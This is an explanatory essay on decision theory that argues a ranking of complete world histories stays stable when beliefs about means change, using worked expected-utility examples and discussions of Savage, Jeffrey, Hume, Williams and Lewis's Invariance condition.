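# Preferences over entire world histories: why they stay stable when beliefs change, and where that stability ends

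## What does it mean to prefer one whole history of the world to another?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit what she believes and wants. An agent is anyone who can deliberate and act, usually a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox maxim for choice under uncertainty is that an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where "value" means value according to the agent herself. The maxim does not specify what these values are assigned to. Options matter for what they lead to, so a theorist has to decide what sort of thing an option leads to.

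Philosophers often take the objects of preference to be world histories. A world history, which decision theorists also call a possible world, is a complete specification of how the world goes, past and future. An agent with preferences over histories ranks them and values an option according to the histories it might bring about. On this picture, she could change her mind about what her actions will achieve without changing her ranking of the possible results. Whether that is right depends on some distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about wanting things.

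### States, histories and sets of histories

A state is how the world is at one moment. When people talk informally about what they want, they often mean a state, such as being out of debt or having a clean kitchen. A history is the whole sequence of states in order, and a person can prefer one history to another even when both lead to the same state.

Suppose Nadia keeps a diary in a drawer, and her brother stays in her flat while she travels. In one history he never opens the drawer. In another he reads the diary, puts it back as he found it, tells nobody, and eventually forgets every word. Suppose also that ten years later no trace of the reading remains, so the world is then in the same state in both histories. Nadia may still much prefer the first history because she did not want him to read the diary. A ranking of states at that later time cannot express her preference, because both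 histories have the same state then.

Nadia can also rank the state of the world on the weekend when the reading happened. But to count that weekend and the later day together, she has to rank sequences of states, which is close to ranking whole histories.

Timing raises a similar difficulty, because someone can prefer a state at one time without preferring it at every time. Nadia likes her flat quiet on weeknights and full of friends on Saturdays. If someone asks her to rank "quiet" against "full of friends", she has no single answer, and she may seem to keep changing her mind. But her ranking of histories is steady. She puts those with quiet weeknights and noisy Saturdays above the others.

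Nobody has a separate opinion about each history. Countless histories differ only in where a grain of sand lay ten thousand years ago, and Nadia is indifferent between them, so a theorist can treat them as one outcome. This is called coarse-graining. For example, "the diary stays unread" describes an enormous set of histories. Nadia can treat that set as a single outcome in her decision as long as she doesn't care about any of the differences between the histories in it. If she cares whether her brother left the diary alone out of respect or just didn't find it, the set is too coarse and she has to split it.

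According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most philosophers take the objects of preference to be propositions, or claims that are either true or false, while economists commonly take them to be bundles of goods. Bundles are an awkward choice because whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. She is really comparing what would come of having them. Propositions are easier to relate to histories, because philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. For example, the proposition that it rains in Leeds on a given date is the set of histories in which it rains there on that date.

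Someone who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would rather have both animals than the cat alone. Most accounts that derive loose preferences like this from more exact ones, including Nicholas Rescher's and Georg Henrik von Wright's, start from complete possible worlds. Critics think it more realistic to start from smaller alternatives that cover only the aspects under consideration. Their proposal bears on whether a finite mind can rank complete histories at all.

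### Preference, utility and credence

Nadia prefers history w to history v when she evaluates w as better than v. If she finds them equally good, she is indifferent. Someone else may rank the two the other way round. Most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that helps explain a person's choices, but one tradition in economics treats statements about preference as descriptions of the choices themselves.

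Preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for any two alternatives, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if w is at least as good as v, and v at least as good as x, then w is at least as good as x. Both conditions have critics. Where they hold over a finite set of alternatives, a theorist can assign each one a number, its utility, so that a preferred alternative always gets a higher number. The utility of a history w is written u(w). In this modern sense, utilities only represent how the agent ranks the alternatives, whatever her reasons, whereas earlier economists used "utility" for a quantity of pleasure.

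Decisions under uncertainty depend on how much better one history is than another, as well as on their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring these differences with lotteries. For Nadia, the best outcome is that she leaves the diary at home and it stays unread, and the worst is that she leaves it and her brother reads it. Carrying it on her travels falls in between, because it stays private but is heavy. We can give the best outcome a utility of 100 and the worst 0, then look for the lottery between those two that she finds exactly as good as carrying the diary for certain. If that lottery has an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome, carrying the diary has a utility of 80. The values 0 and 100 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but once they are fixed, her preferences determine the number in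 between.

So much for what she wants. Her credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, measured as a probability from 0 to 1. Her options are the courses of action open to her. An instrumental belief is a belief about which history an option would bring about, and since people are rarely sure of this, it usually takes the form of credences spread over many histories. Write P(w | A) for her credence that w is the actual history, given that she takes option A. The expected utility of A is then

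U(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w), summing over all histories w.

For each history, multiply its utility by its probability given the option, and add up the results. Suppose Nadia has a credence of 0.1 that her brother will read the diary if she leaves it. Leaving it is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Carrying it is worth 80, because she is certain of what that brings, and so she leaves it in the drawer. The sum runs over a few sets of histories here, which is harmless as long as she is indifferent within each set. (Some decision theorists would replace P(w | A) with a measure of what the option would cause, as opposed to what it is evidence for. That dispute concerns the probabilities and leaves u(w) alone.)

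### Savage's scheme and Jeffrey's

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage built his theory from acts, states and consequences. A state is a way the world might be that the agent cannot control and is unsure about, and it can concern any period, not only a single moment. Consequences are the good or bad events that ultimately matter to her. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and the value of an act f is the sum, over the states s, of P(s) × u(f(s)), where P is the agent's probability and u is her utility. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. The year has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. If the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not, living on it has an expected utility of 110, so she should go.

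As Thoma points out, this table leaves out far too much. The would-be sailor also cares whether she will have enough money, so "life on a boat, no storm damage" covers outcomes that she values differently. Savage wanted a consequence to include everything that might happen to the person. James Joyce, a later decision theorist, gives a sharper test. The description of an outcome is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer that outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it.

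Savage's kitchen example shows how quickly Joyce's test makes past events relevant. In the version Jeffrey discusses in *Savage's Omelet* (put online in 2022), five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, still unbroken, must go into the omelet or go to waste. If the cook throws it away unopened, dinner is a five-egg omelet whether the egg was good or rotten. A cook who minds waste will count these as two different consequences, even though the omelet is the same. If we keep applying the test, a consequence becomes a complete history, or a set of histories between which the agent is indifferent.

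This much detail causes trouble in Savage's theory, because his theorem requires an act for every possible assignment of consequences to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who enjoys lemonade more in hot weather. "I drink lemonade in hot weather" then has to be one of the consequences, and she must rank an act that yields this consequence when the weather is cold. It is hard to see what it would mean to prefer such an act to another.

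Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids the problem by making acts, states and consequences all propositions. An act is just a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways p₁, p₂ and so on in which p could be true, each weighted by its probability given p:

Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) × Des(pᵢ).

Dividing p into single histories turns this into the formula for U(A) above. Jeffrey's probabilities are conditional on the act, so an act may affect how likely the results are. In Savage's theory the probabilities of the states must not depend on the act, so a smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use her lifespan as a state, because smoking shortens it. She has to use something like her body's tendency to react to smoke. Jeffrey's theory lets her describe the decision as she sees it, by considering how likely a long life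 is if she smokes and if she quits.

Jeffrey's scheme also shows how much an ordinary preference depends on belief. How desirable it is to own a boat depends on how likely one thinks the boat is to float. For most propositions people would mention, the value is an average weighted by credences, so it changes when the credences change.

### Fundamental and derived preferences

Suppose a friend offers Nadia her choice of two lottery tickets. She has no reason to favour either, so she is indifferent. Then she learns that one has this week's winning number, and she now prefers that one.

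Nadia now prefers the left ticket, which she did not a minute ago, but she has preferred winning to losing all along. In the formula, the probability of winning has gone from tiny to 1 given the left ticket, and from tiny to 0 given the right ticket (supposing there is only one winner). The utilities of the winning and losing histories have not changed. Her preference for the left ticket is a derived preference, meaning that she holds it because of a more fundamental preference, for winning, and a belief about means, that this ticket wins. She would lose the derived preference if she lost that belief, or if she stopped caring about money, however sure she remained about the number.

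Winning is probably a means as well. She may want the money to pay off a loan, and want to be rid of the loan so that she can stop worrying. If she keeps asking herself why, she should eventually reach something she just likes better than the alternative. A preference is fundamental if it does not rest on another preference together with a belief. This definition leaves open whether fundamental preferences change.

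The same preference can be fundamental in one person and derived in another. One neighbour wants a quiet street because she thinks it will help her sleep, and another simply likes quiet. A preference can also be both in the same person. A man may prefer cycling to work over taking the bus both for its own sake and because he believes it is good for his heart. If his doctor tells him that it does nothing for his heart, he loses the second reason but may well keep cycling for the first.

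## How can someone choose the option whose result she ranks last?

A derived preference depends on a belief about means, and that belief may be false. Someone can therefore prefer and choose an option that leads to the history she likes least.

Suppose a patient assigns a utility of 10 to a quick recovery from her illness, 6 to a slow recovery and 0 to lasting harm. (Each of these outcomes is really a large set of histories, but suppose she is indifferent among the histories within each set.) She can take a white pill, take a brown pill or wait. In fact, the white pill would do her lasting harm, the brown pill would cure her quickly, and waiting would lead to a slow recovery.

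She does not know this. She has a credence of 0.9 that the white pill would cure her quickly and 0.1 that it would harm her. For the brown pill, those credences are 0.2 and 0.8. She is certain that waiting would bring a slow recovery. The white pill is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 to her, waiting is worth 6, and the brown pill is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so she takes the white pill.

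We can rank options by result, using the agent's preferences among the histories they would in fact produce, or by expectation, using their expected utility under her credences.

| Option | What it would in fact bring | Rank by result | Expected utility for her | Rank by expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pill | Lasting harm (0) | Last | 9 | First |
| Waiting | Slow recovery (6) | Second | 6 | Second |
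| Brown pill | Quick recovery (10) | First | 2 | Last |

One order is the exact reverse of the other. A credence lower than 0.9 can also lead her to the wrong choice. If p is her credence that the white pill would cure her, and she gives the rest of her credence to harm, the pill is worth 10p to her, so she will prefer it to waiting whenever p is above 0.6.

Her brother, who knows what the pills do, might say that she chose what she ranks lowest. He is right if he means that her choice led to the history she ranks lowest, but wrong if he means that she took the option she liked least. That option was the brown pill, which she didn't take. People have the same trouble describing Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, without wanting to marry his mother.

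Her preferences don't conflict, even though she prefers a slow recovery to lasting harm and also prefers the white pill, which brings lasting harm, to waiting, which brings a slow recovery. To contradict herself, she would have to prefer one thing to a second and also the second to the first. Her first preference is between two histories, while her other preference is between two options, each of which she values by averaging over the histories she thinks it might lead to. We could derive a contradiction only by replacing "the white pill" with "lasting harm" in her preference, and she would accept that replacement only if she believed the pill was harmful.

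### When the result is a matter of chance

In the cases so far, there was a fact about what each option would bring. Suppose instead that the white pill cures nine in ten patients like her and harms the rest, and that nothing about her body or the pill settles in advance whether it will cure or harm her. She knows all this and takes the pill, and it harms her. She was unlucky rather than mistaken, because her credences matched the chances.

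Rank by result is harder to define here. The pill she took led to a particular history, which has a place in her ranking. But there may be no fact about which history a chancy option she turned down would have produced, just as there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed (philosophers disagree about the coin). If there is no such fact, the option has no rank by result.

We can still rank the options by expected utility, using the real chances instead of her credences. The white pill is then worth 9 and comes first, although it harmed her. If it really cures only one patient in twenty and harms the others, it is worth 0.5. A patient who takes it with a credence of 0.9 in a cure is then making a mistake, even if it happens to cure her. In the table and in the cases below, the facts determine what each option would bring.

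### Doing what seems best without doing what one wants

Socrates puts forward a version of this idea in Plato's *Gorgias* (W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation). He is arguing with Polus, who envies despots because they can put people to death, banish them or take their property as they see fit. Socrates replies that despots and orators do what they think best but not what they wish, which Polus calls monstrous.

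Socrates defends it with two examples. Someone who takes painful medicine on a doctor's orders wishes to be healthy, not to take the medicine. A merchant who goes to sea doesn't wish for the danger and trouble of the voyage, only for the wealth at the end of it. In general, when someone does one thing for the sake of another, he wishes for the thing he is aiming at. People kill or banish others because they think they themselves will be better off. Suppose a despot has a man put to death because he thinks this is better for himself, when it is really worse. According to Plato's Socrates, the despot does what he thinks fit but not what he wishes, and he doesn't have great power if power is supposed to be good for the person who has it.

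The patient with the white pill fits this description. But Socrates seems to change his position. At first he says that we do not wish for the things we do as means. A little later he says that we do wish to kill or banish people if it is beneficial, and do not if it is harmful. On this later view, whether someone wishes to do something depends on what its results would actually be, so the patient does not wish to take the white pill, even if she says she does. Most people now would say that she does want to take it, because she wants to get well and thinks it will work. This derived preference is strong enough to make her swallow the pill. Socrates reserves "wish" for what she would want if she were right about the results.

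Socrates also has a wider kind of error in mind. Polus's example of a happy wrongdoer is Archelaus, who murdered his way to the throne of Macedonia. Archelaus presumably knew what the murders would get him. Socrates still considers him wretched, if he is unjust, because Socrates thinks doing wrong is the greatest of evils. If Archelaus wants to be happy and rules as a means to that, Socrates can accuse him of a false belief about means. If Archelaus just prefers histories in which he rules, he got what he ranked first, and Socrates is objecting to the ranking.

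David Hume's argument in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), rules out that objection. He argues that a passion, which for him includes desires as well as emotions, does not represent anything. Being angry no more represents the world than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Only something that represents the world can conflict with the truth about it, so a passion cannot be false. Hume thinks we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads us to choose means that will not achieve our end. Even then, he says, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion.

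On this view, the patient's credences are at fault, but her wish to recover is not. Her wish for the pill is what Hume calls "secondary", meaning that it depends on her supposing that the pill causes recovery. She would stop wanting the pill if she found out that it doesn't.

Hume goes on to say that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. One can reject this and still accept his diagnosis of the pill. A follower of Socrates could agree that the patient was mistaken only about the pill, but think that some rankings of histories are mistaken in themselves.

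### Being wrong about the alternative

The patient is wrong about the pill she takes, but someone can also end up with the worst result available because he is wrong about an option he turns down. Decancq's *Taking Preferences Seriously* (2013), a review of the philosopher Daniel Hausman's book *Preference, Value, Choice and Welfare*, quotes Hausman's example of Romeo. Romeo finds Juliet in her family's tomb, apparently dead, but she is alive and has taken a potion that simulates death. He does not want to live without her, so he drinks poison. His real choice is between dying and eloping with Juliet, and he chooses to die, although he does not prefer death to a life with her.

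Romeo is right that the poison will kill him, but wrong about what would happen if he didn't drink it. Suppose life with Juliet has a utility of 10 for him, death 3 and life without her 0. If p is his credence that she is alive, not drinking has an expected utility of 10p, so he will drink if p is below 0.3. He believes he is standing over her corpse, so p is close to zero and he drinks.

Romeo prefers life with Juliet to death, and death to life without her. He takes the poison because he thinks she is dead. But she is alive, so the only results he can bring about are life with her and death, and the poison brings the one he ranks lower. How an option's result ranks depends on what the other options would have led to, and the agent may be wrong about any of those results.

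Hausman uses the case to argue against economists who equate preference with choice. Beck (2024) also argues against them in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, using the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado.

### Is the choice irrational?

Given her credences, the patient chose the option with the greatest expected utility, as the orthodox maxim requires. Whether those credences were reasonable depends on how she acquired them.

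Suppose a laboratory mixed up her blood sample with someone else's. Her doctor read the report carefully and told her that the white pill would very probably cure her and the brown one would probably harm her. It is hard to blame her for believing this. Now suppose she got the same credences from an anonymous comment on the internet and did not read the leaflet in the box, which listed who must not take the white pill. She makes the same choice and suffers the same harm, but this time she has been careless about what she believes. Hume calls a judgement unreasonable for being false, so by his wording she is equally unreasonable in both cases.

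Carelessness is sometimes a poor choice even by the agent's own figures. Suppose she could learn for certain from the leaflet whether the white pill will cure or harm her. She has a credence of 0.9 that the news will be good, in which case she will take the pill and get 10, and 0.1 that it will be bad, in which case she will wait and get 6. Reading the leaflet first is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, compared with 9 for taking the pill straight away. She ought to read it unless reading itself lowers her total by more than 0.6.

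This doesn't work for someone who is completely sure of a cure. She expects 10 whether or not she reads the leaflet, so by her own figures reading it is pointless. We can criticise her only for being surer than her evidence justified, which is a criticism of her beliefs and not of her choice given those beliefs.

Weakness of will is a different case. A patient with the same credences might judge that she ought to take the white pill, but be unable to face swallowing it, and so wait. Her credences are as far from the truth as the first patient's, but they do not explain why she waits, since by her own expectation waiting is only second best. More evidence in favour of the pill would not help her. She does better than the patient who took the pill, because waiting leads to a slow recovery, so we cannot tell from how a choice turned out whether the person who made it was rational.

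Hume thought that people often knowingly act against their interest. He explained this as a contest between calm passions, such as the love of life, and violent ones, such as fear of some immediate threat. We say that someone has strength of mind when her calm passions usually win. On his view, the patient who cannot swallow the pill is not making a mistake in reasoning, because preferring what one admits is the lesser good is not contrary to reason.

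Hausman's account of preference excludes such cases. He takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, one that includes everything the agent considers relevant to the choice. According to Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, this implies that agents choose whatever they rank highest among the options they believe they have, so nobody can choose against her own preferences. The patient's dread of swallowing then counts toward her ranking, and she prefers to wait. Lehtinen accepts that economists can reasonably use this notion, although it prevents them from discussing weakness of will.

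Lehtinen is less convinced by Hausman's reading of an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen is on a plane and pulls down his window shade so that another passenger can play a silly computer game. Hausman says that, since Sen accepts the rules of courtesy, he most prefers to lower the shade. Lehtinen finds this implausible. Sen knew what his options were, and it seems more natural to say that, out of courtesy, he did something he would rather not have done.

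On Hausman's view, only a false or uncertain belief can lead someone to choose an option whose result she ranks below another she could have had. If Lehtinen is right about the shade, courtesy can also lead someone to choose such an option. Both can agree that the patient who took the white pill preferred it and was wrong about what it would do.

### Did she have a reason to take the pill?

If we had asked the patient why she was taking the white pill, she would have said that it was going to cure her. Philosophers disagree about whether she had a reason to take it. In a well-known discussion of the problem, *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams says it would be very odd to claim that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. He only thinks he has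 one. But if he does drink it, we can explain what he did by what he wanted and believed, and the explanation would have the same form if it had been gin.

Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink. He is discussing what he calls internal reasons, which depend on the agent's own motives, including loyalties and projects as well as desires. He proposes that a desire gives someone no reason to do something if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that doing it would serve the desire. We can describe the man as wanting to drink what is in this bottle, a desire that depends on a false belief, or as wanting gin, in which case he is wrong about how to get it. In the terms used here, he has a derived preference for this drink and a more fundamental one for gin.

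By this rule, the patient had no reason to take the white pill, although she thought she did, and she had a reason to take the brown pill without knowing it. Williams allows for reasons that the agent is unaware of, but only if the unknown fact bears fairly closely and immediately on what she might do. Otherwise he would say only that she would have a reason if she knew the fact. A brown pill on her bedside table probably meets this condition, unlike a cure that nobody has discovered yet, which probably doesn't.

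The rule is about false beliefs, not bad outcomes. If she takes the white pill knowing that it cures nine patients in ten, she had a reason to take it even if it doesn't cure her.

Williams also grants that someone who acts on a false belief can be acting rationally relative to that belief. So he thinks it can be rational, in this sense, to do something one has no reason to do. Some philosophers reject this because they think that if it is rational for someone to do something, she must have some reason to do it. They conclude that a false claim such as "this pill will cure me" can be a reason she has.

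Others answer by distinguishing two senses of "reason". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most contemporary philosophers separate normative reasons from motivating ones. Roughly, a normative reason favours or justifies an action, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge. A motivating reason is something the agent takes to favour her action and that guides her in acting. On this view, the patient had a motivating reason to take the white pill but no normative reason. Jonathan Dancy, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thinks these labels mark the questions of whether a reason moved the agent and whether it was a good one.

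It remains unclear what someone's motivating reason is when she acts on a false belief. *Was Sally's reason for running from the bear that she thought it was chasing her?* considers whether Sally's reason is that a bear is chasing her or that she believes one is. If there is no bear, it is hard to see how its chasing her could explain anything, whereas she does have the belief. But Sally was presumably thinking about the bear and not about her own state of mind. Having a belief can also be a reason for something quite different from what its content would support. If a man believes, on no evidence, that his neighbours are poisoning his food, his having that belief is a reason to see a psychiatrist, whereas the poisoning, if it were real, would be a reason to call the police. Some philosophers therefore say that people in the patient's position act on a merely apparent reason.

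All these answers assume that the patient wants to avoid harm. Some philosophers also believe in external reasons, which someone can have whatever her motives are. Williams takes an example from a Henry James story, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he should join the army because his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams argues that Owen could have an external reason to join only if correct deliberation would lead him to want to. But deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If he could come to want to join by reasoning from those motives, the reason would be internal. If he could not, Williams sees no rational way for him to come to want it.

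Finlay (2009) claims that readers have universally misunderstood Williams's argument, and that it is strangely weak on the standard interpretations. Williams's verdict on the petrol does not depend on that argument, since someone who believes in external reasons can also say that the man has no reason to drink it. The two sides would disagree about a patient who knew exactly what the white pill does and still wanted the harm after full reflection. Williams would have to say that she has no reason to refuse the pill, provided that none of her other motives counts against it, while a believer in external reasons could say that she does have one.

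## Why does a ranking of histories survive a change of belief about means?

Suppose the patient has the white pill in her hand when the pharmacist calls. He swapped the labels on the two bottles, so what the doctor told her about each pill applies to the other. He has also reviewed her test results and is more certain than the doctor was about how each drug would affect her. She now has a credence of 0.95 that the brown pill would cure her quickly and 0.05 that it would harm her. For the white pill, these credences are reversed.

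| Option | Credence in a quick recovery before the call | Expected utility before | Credence in a quick recovery after the call | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pill | 0.9 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Waiting | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Brown pill | 0.2 | 2 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

The call has reversed her ranking of the options, but she still prefers a quick recovery (10) to a slow one (6), and a slow one to lasting harm (0). It would be odd if news about labels had made lasting harm seem less bad to her.

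Before the call, she thought that if she recovered quickly, it would be because of the white pill. Now she thinks it would be because of the brown one. She values a quick recovery at 10 whichever pill causes it, so its average value is still 10 however likely she thinks each cause is. If the brown pill tasted so foul that she valued a recovery through it at only 8, "quick recovery" would have been worth just under 10 before the call and just over 8 after it, and the set of outcomes would have been too coarse.

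### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the example is as follows.

1. A history settles every fact, past, present and future.
2. News gives someone grounds to value a thing differently only if it bears on some fact that the thing leaves open.
3. So news gives her no grounds to value any history differently (from 1 and 2).
4. The value of an option A is Σ P(w | A) × u(w), summing over all histories w.
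5. To change one's mind about means is to change P(w | A) for some of one's options.
6. So a change of mind about means can alter the values of her options, and their order, but gives her no grounds to rank the histories differently (from 3, 4 and 5).

If P is her old credence function and P* her new one, and u stays the same, the value of an option changes by

U*(A) − U(A) = Σ [P*(w | A) − P(w | A)] × u(w).

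For the white pill, the change is (0.05 − 0.9) × 10 + (0.95 − 0.1) × 0 = −8.5, so its expected value falls from 9 to 0.5.

The algebra assumes, rather than proves, that her utilities are the same before and after the call. We could have written u* for her new utilities without making any mistake in the arithmetic. The justification for keeping u fixed is the claim that news affects what something is worth only through facts that thing leaves open. If that is right, news can't change what a history is worth, because a history leaves no facts open.

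Jeffrey's theory gives some support to that claim. In his theory, a proposition's desirability is a weighted average over the ways it could be true, and news changes the desirability by changing the weights. A single history can be true in only one way, so there are no weights to change. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) says that, on the standard picture, how much an agent desires a proposition that is true in exactly one possible world does not depend on her beliefs.

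The dispute over how to work out the probabilities doesn't affect the ranking of histories. *Supposition and Choice* defines expected value in a way that is meant to be neutral between rival decision theories, and only the revised probabilities in that definition are open to dispute.

Premise 2 is about grounds, so the argument does not rule out someone hearing a piece of news and coming away wanting different things without having inferred anything from it. Economists and political scientists often do rule this out. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, describe standard rational choice theory as holding fundamental preferences fixed and attributing every change in preferences between options to learning. They object that people's preferences also change through experiences and psychological changes other than learning information. *Becker's thesis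 and three models of preference change* treats the standard approach as one of three models. In that model, fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed and new information accounts for every change. The argument supports the model's treatment of information, but does not show that only information changes what people want.

### Describing an outcome until news can't reverse it

Most of what people say they want leaves a great deal open. Richard Bradley gives the example of wealth, which we might want in a wide range of circumstances, but not if it would make other people envious enough to kill us. (He uses it to question whether we have any preferences that nothing we could learn would change.)

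Suppose Ines values being wealthy and left in peace at 10, being wealthy and murdered for it at −100, and staying as she is at 0. She thinks that if she were wealthy, she would have a 0.01 probability of being murdered for it. Wealth is then worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, so she wants it. Then she reads that a gang in her city is killing lottery winners, and her probability rises to 0.2. Wealth is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, so she would rather stay as she is. Her preference reverses once the probability passes one in eleven.

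She can protect her preference from such news by describing what she wants more fully, as being wealthy and safe from murderous envy. She still prefers that to staying as she is, however many gangs there are. But she might learn that the money would come from a mine that poisons a village, so she adds that nobody has suffered for it. Then she realizes that she and her sister might fall out over the money, and she has to add something about that too.

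The alternative also needs a fuller description. "Staying as I am" is less attractive if she is about to lose her job, so it should specify whether she keeps it. She can go on splitting outcomes like this, much as Joyce's test requires, until no fact she might learn would reverse her preference. She must reach that point by the time she has described complete histories, since nothing is then left to learn about either one. She will reach it much sooner if she cares about only a few things.

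Schwarz's *Three kinds of preference* distinguishes causal from evidential preference. To prefer X causally is to judge that things would be better if X were the case, and to prefer it evidentially is to judge that they are better if X is the case. The two can differ. If someone sees her doctor every week, that is bad news about her health, although the visits don't make her ill. But according to Schwarz, the two kinds of preference coincide for maximally specific propositions, and also for propositions specific enough to settle everything that matters to the agent. If we already know exactly how healthy she is and what her visits do for her, the visits are no further evidence of poor health.

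The news about the gang moved Ines's credence from one wealthy outcome to another but left the values 10, −100 and 0 unchanged. She ranks some histories in which she is wealthy above staying as she is and others far below it, so there may be no plain answer to whether she prefers wealth as such.

### Lewis's Invariance condition

David Lewis made a closely related assumption for a different purpose, which was to defend Hume's view of motivation in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as belief II* (1996). One way to oppose Hume is to say that rationality restricts which beliefs and desires a person can have together. *Desire Beyond Belief* gives the example of someone who insists that believing something to be good, to a certain degree, requires desiring it to a corresponding degree. Lewis stated this requirement precisely and called it Desire-as-Belief. If V(A) is how much a rational agent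 desires A, and Å ("A halo") is the proposition that A is good, then V(A) = P(Å).

Lewis's argument against Desire-as-Belief relies on a condition that Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, call Invariance. If V_A is the agent's desirability function after learning that A is true, the condition is that, for every proposition A,

V_A(A) = V(A).

Learning that something is true does not change how desirable it is. Bradley and Stefánsson add in a footnote that Lewis's 1988 argument assumed this only for maximally specific propositions, which are single histories.

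The desirability of wealth fell when Ines read about the gang, but this is consistent with the general condition, because Invariance only concerns what happens when she learns that she is wealthy. The value 8.9 was an average over histories in which she is wealthy. If she now learns only that she is wealthy, she still thinks there is a 0.01 probability that someone will murder her for it, so the average is still 8.9. In symbols, once she has learned A, her credence in w given A is the same P(w | A) as before, so V(A) cannot change unless u(w) does. Bradley and Stefánsson report that Lewis made the same point, that Invariance holds for a proposition if it holds for all the maximally specific cases that make it up.

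Lewis's condition therefore doesn't quite fit the patient's case, because she learned something about labels, not that some particular history was actual. For her ranking to survive, the comparative value of any two histories must stay the same whatever she learns, as long as both remain possible. From here on, "Invariance" refers to this requirement, except where the report discusses Lewis's own condition.

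If Desire-as-Belief is true both before and after the agent learns A, and by Invariance learning A doesn't change V(A), then learning A can't change P(Å) either. So A and Å must be probabilistically independent. Suppose they are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. Now the agent learns that at least one of them is true, which had a probability of 0.75. Her credence in Å rises to 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, but her credence in Å given A is still one half. A and Å are no longer independent, so Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can't both hold for her any more. Lewis kept Invariance and rejected Desire-as-Belief.

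Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also rejects this argument but grants Invariance. He objects that Lewis treats A and Å as logically independent. Campbell argues that if Desire-as-Belief is true, the agent's credence in Å must be her credence that a good state of affairs obtains given A. That credence already supposes A, so learning A cannot change it.

### A zero that moves

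Bradley and Stefánsson think Invariance is false, and that it conflicts with the theory of Jeffrey's that Lewis was using. Their reason has to do with tautologies, propositions such as "it will rain or it won't" that are true in every possible history. Jeffrey gives the tautology a fixed desirability, by convention zero, since it is no news to anyone that it is true. But the tautology is also equivalent to "B or not B", for any B, so by his averaging formula

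V(T) = V(B) × P(B) + V(not B) × P(not B).

When the agent becomes certain of B, the last term disappears and V(B) must equal V(T), which is zero, however desirable B was before. This also holds when B is a single history. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* also argues that Invariance conflicts with other assumptions, although it attributes to both Jeffrey and Joyce a thesis that implies Invariance.

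This result is less strange if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, you won't be excited to hear that you will, but you would be devastated to hear that you won't. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that we get the same pattern if we measure desire by what someone would give up to make something true, because she has no reason to give up anything for what she knows she already has. They quote Socrates's claim in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't yet have.

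Does this mean that the patient's ranking changes? Suppose that, before she has decided anything, she has a credence of 0.5 that she will recover quickly, 0.3 that she will recover slowly and 0.2 that she will suffer lasting harm. On the original scale, her prospects average 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.8, so we subtract 6.8 from every value to set the tautology at zero. Then she learns that she will not suffer lasting harm. Her credences in a quick and a slow recovery become 0.625 and 0.375, the average rises to 8.5, and we subtract 8.5 instead.

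| Outcome | Original scale | Tautology at zero, before the news | Tautology at zero, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery | 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Slow recovery | 6 | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| Lasting harm | 0 | −6.8 | undefined |

Both remaining figures have dropped by 1.7, but a quick recovery is still better than a slow one by 4. Similarly, if runners' times are measured against the average, everyone else's figure gets worse when the slowest runner drops out, although nobody has run any slower. The value of every option also changes by the same amount, so she will make the same choice.

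In general, if we hold fixed how much better one history is than another, setting the tautology at zero means subtracting the same number from every history, which leaves their order unchanged. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the failure of Invariance in Jeffrey's theory doesn't imply any change in which worlds are better than which. They attribute the failure to how the theory puts numbers on desirability. They admit that this won't satisfy someone who takes the numbers to be basic, but they find that view very implausible, because we usually take numbers for length or temperature to represent facts about which things are longer or warmer. So they have refuted the numerical condition Lewis used, within Jeffrey's theory as normally understood, but not the comparative condition that the patient needs.

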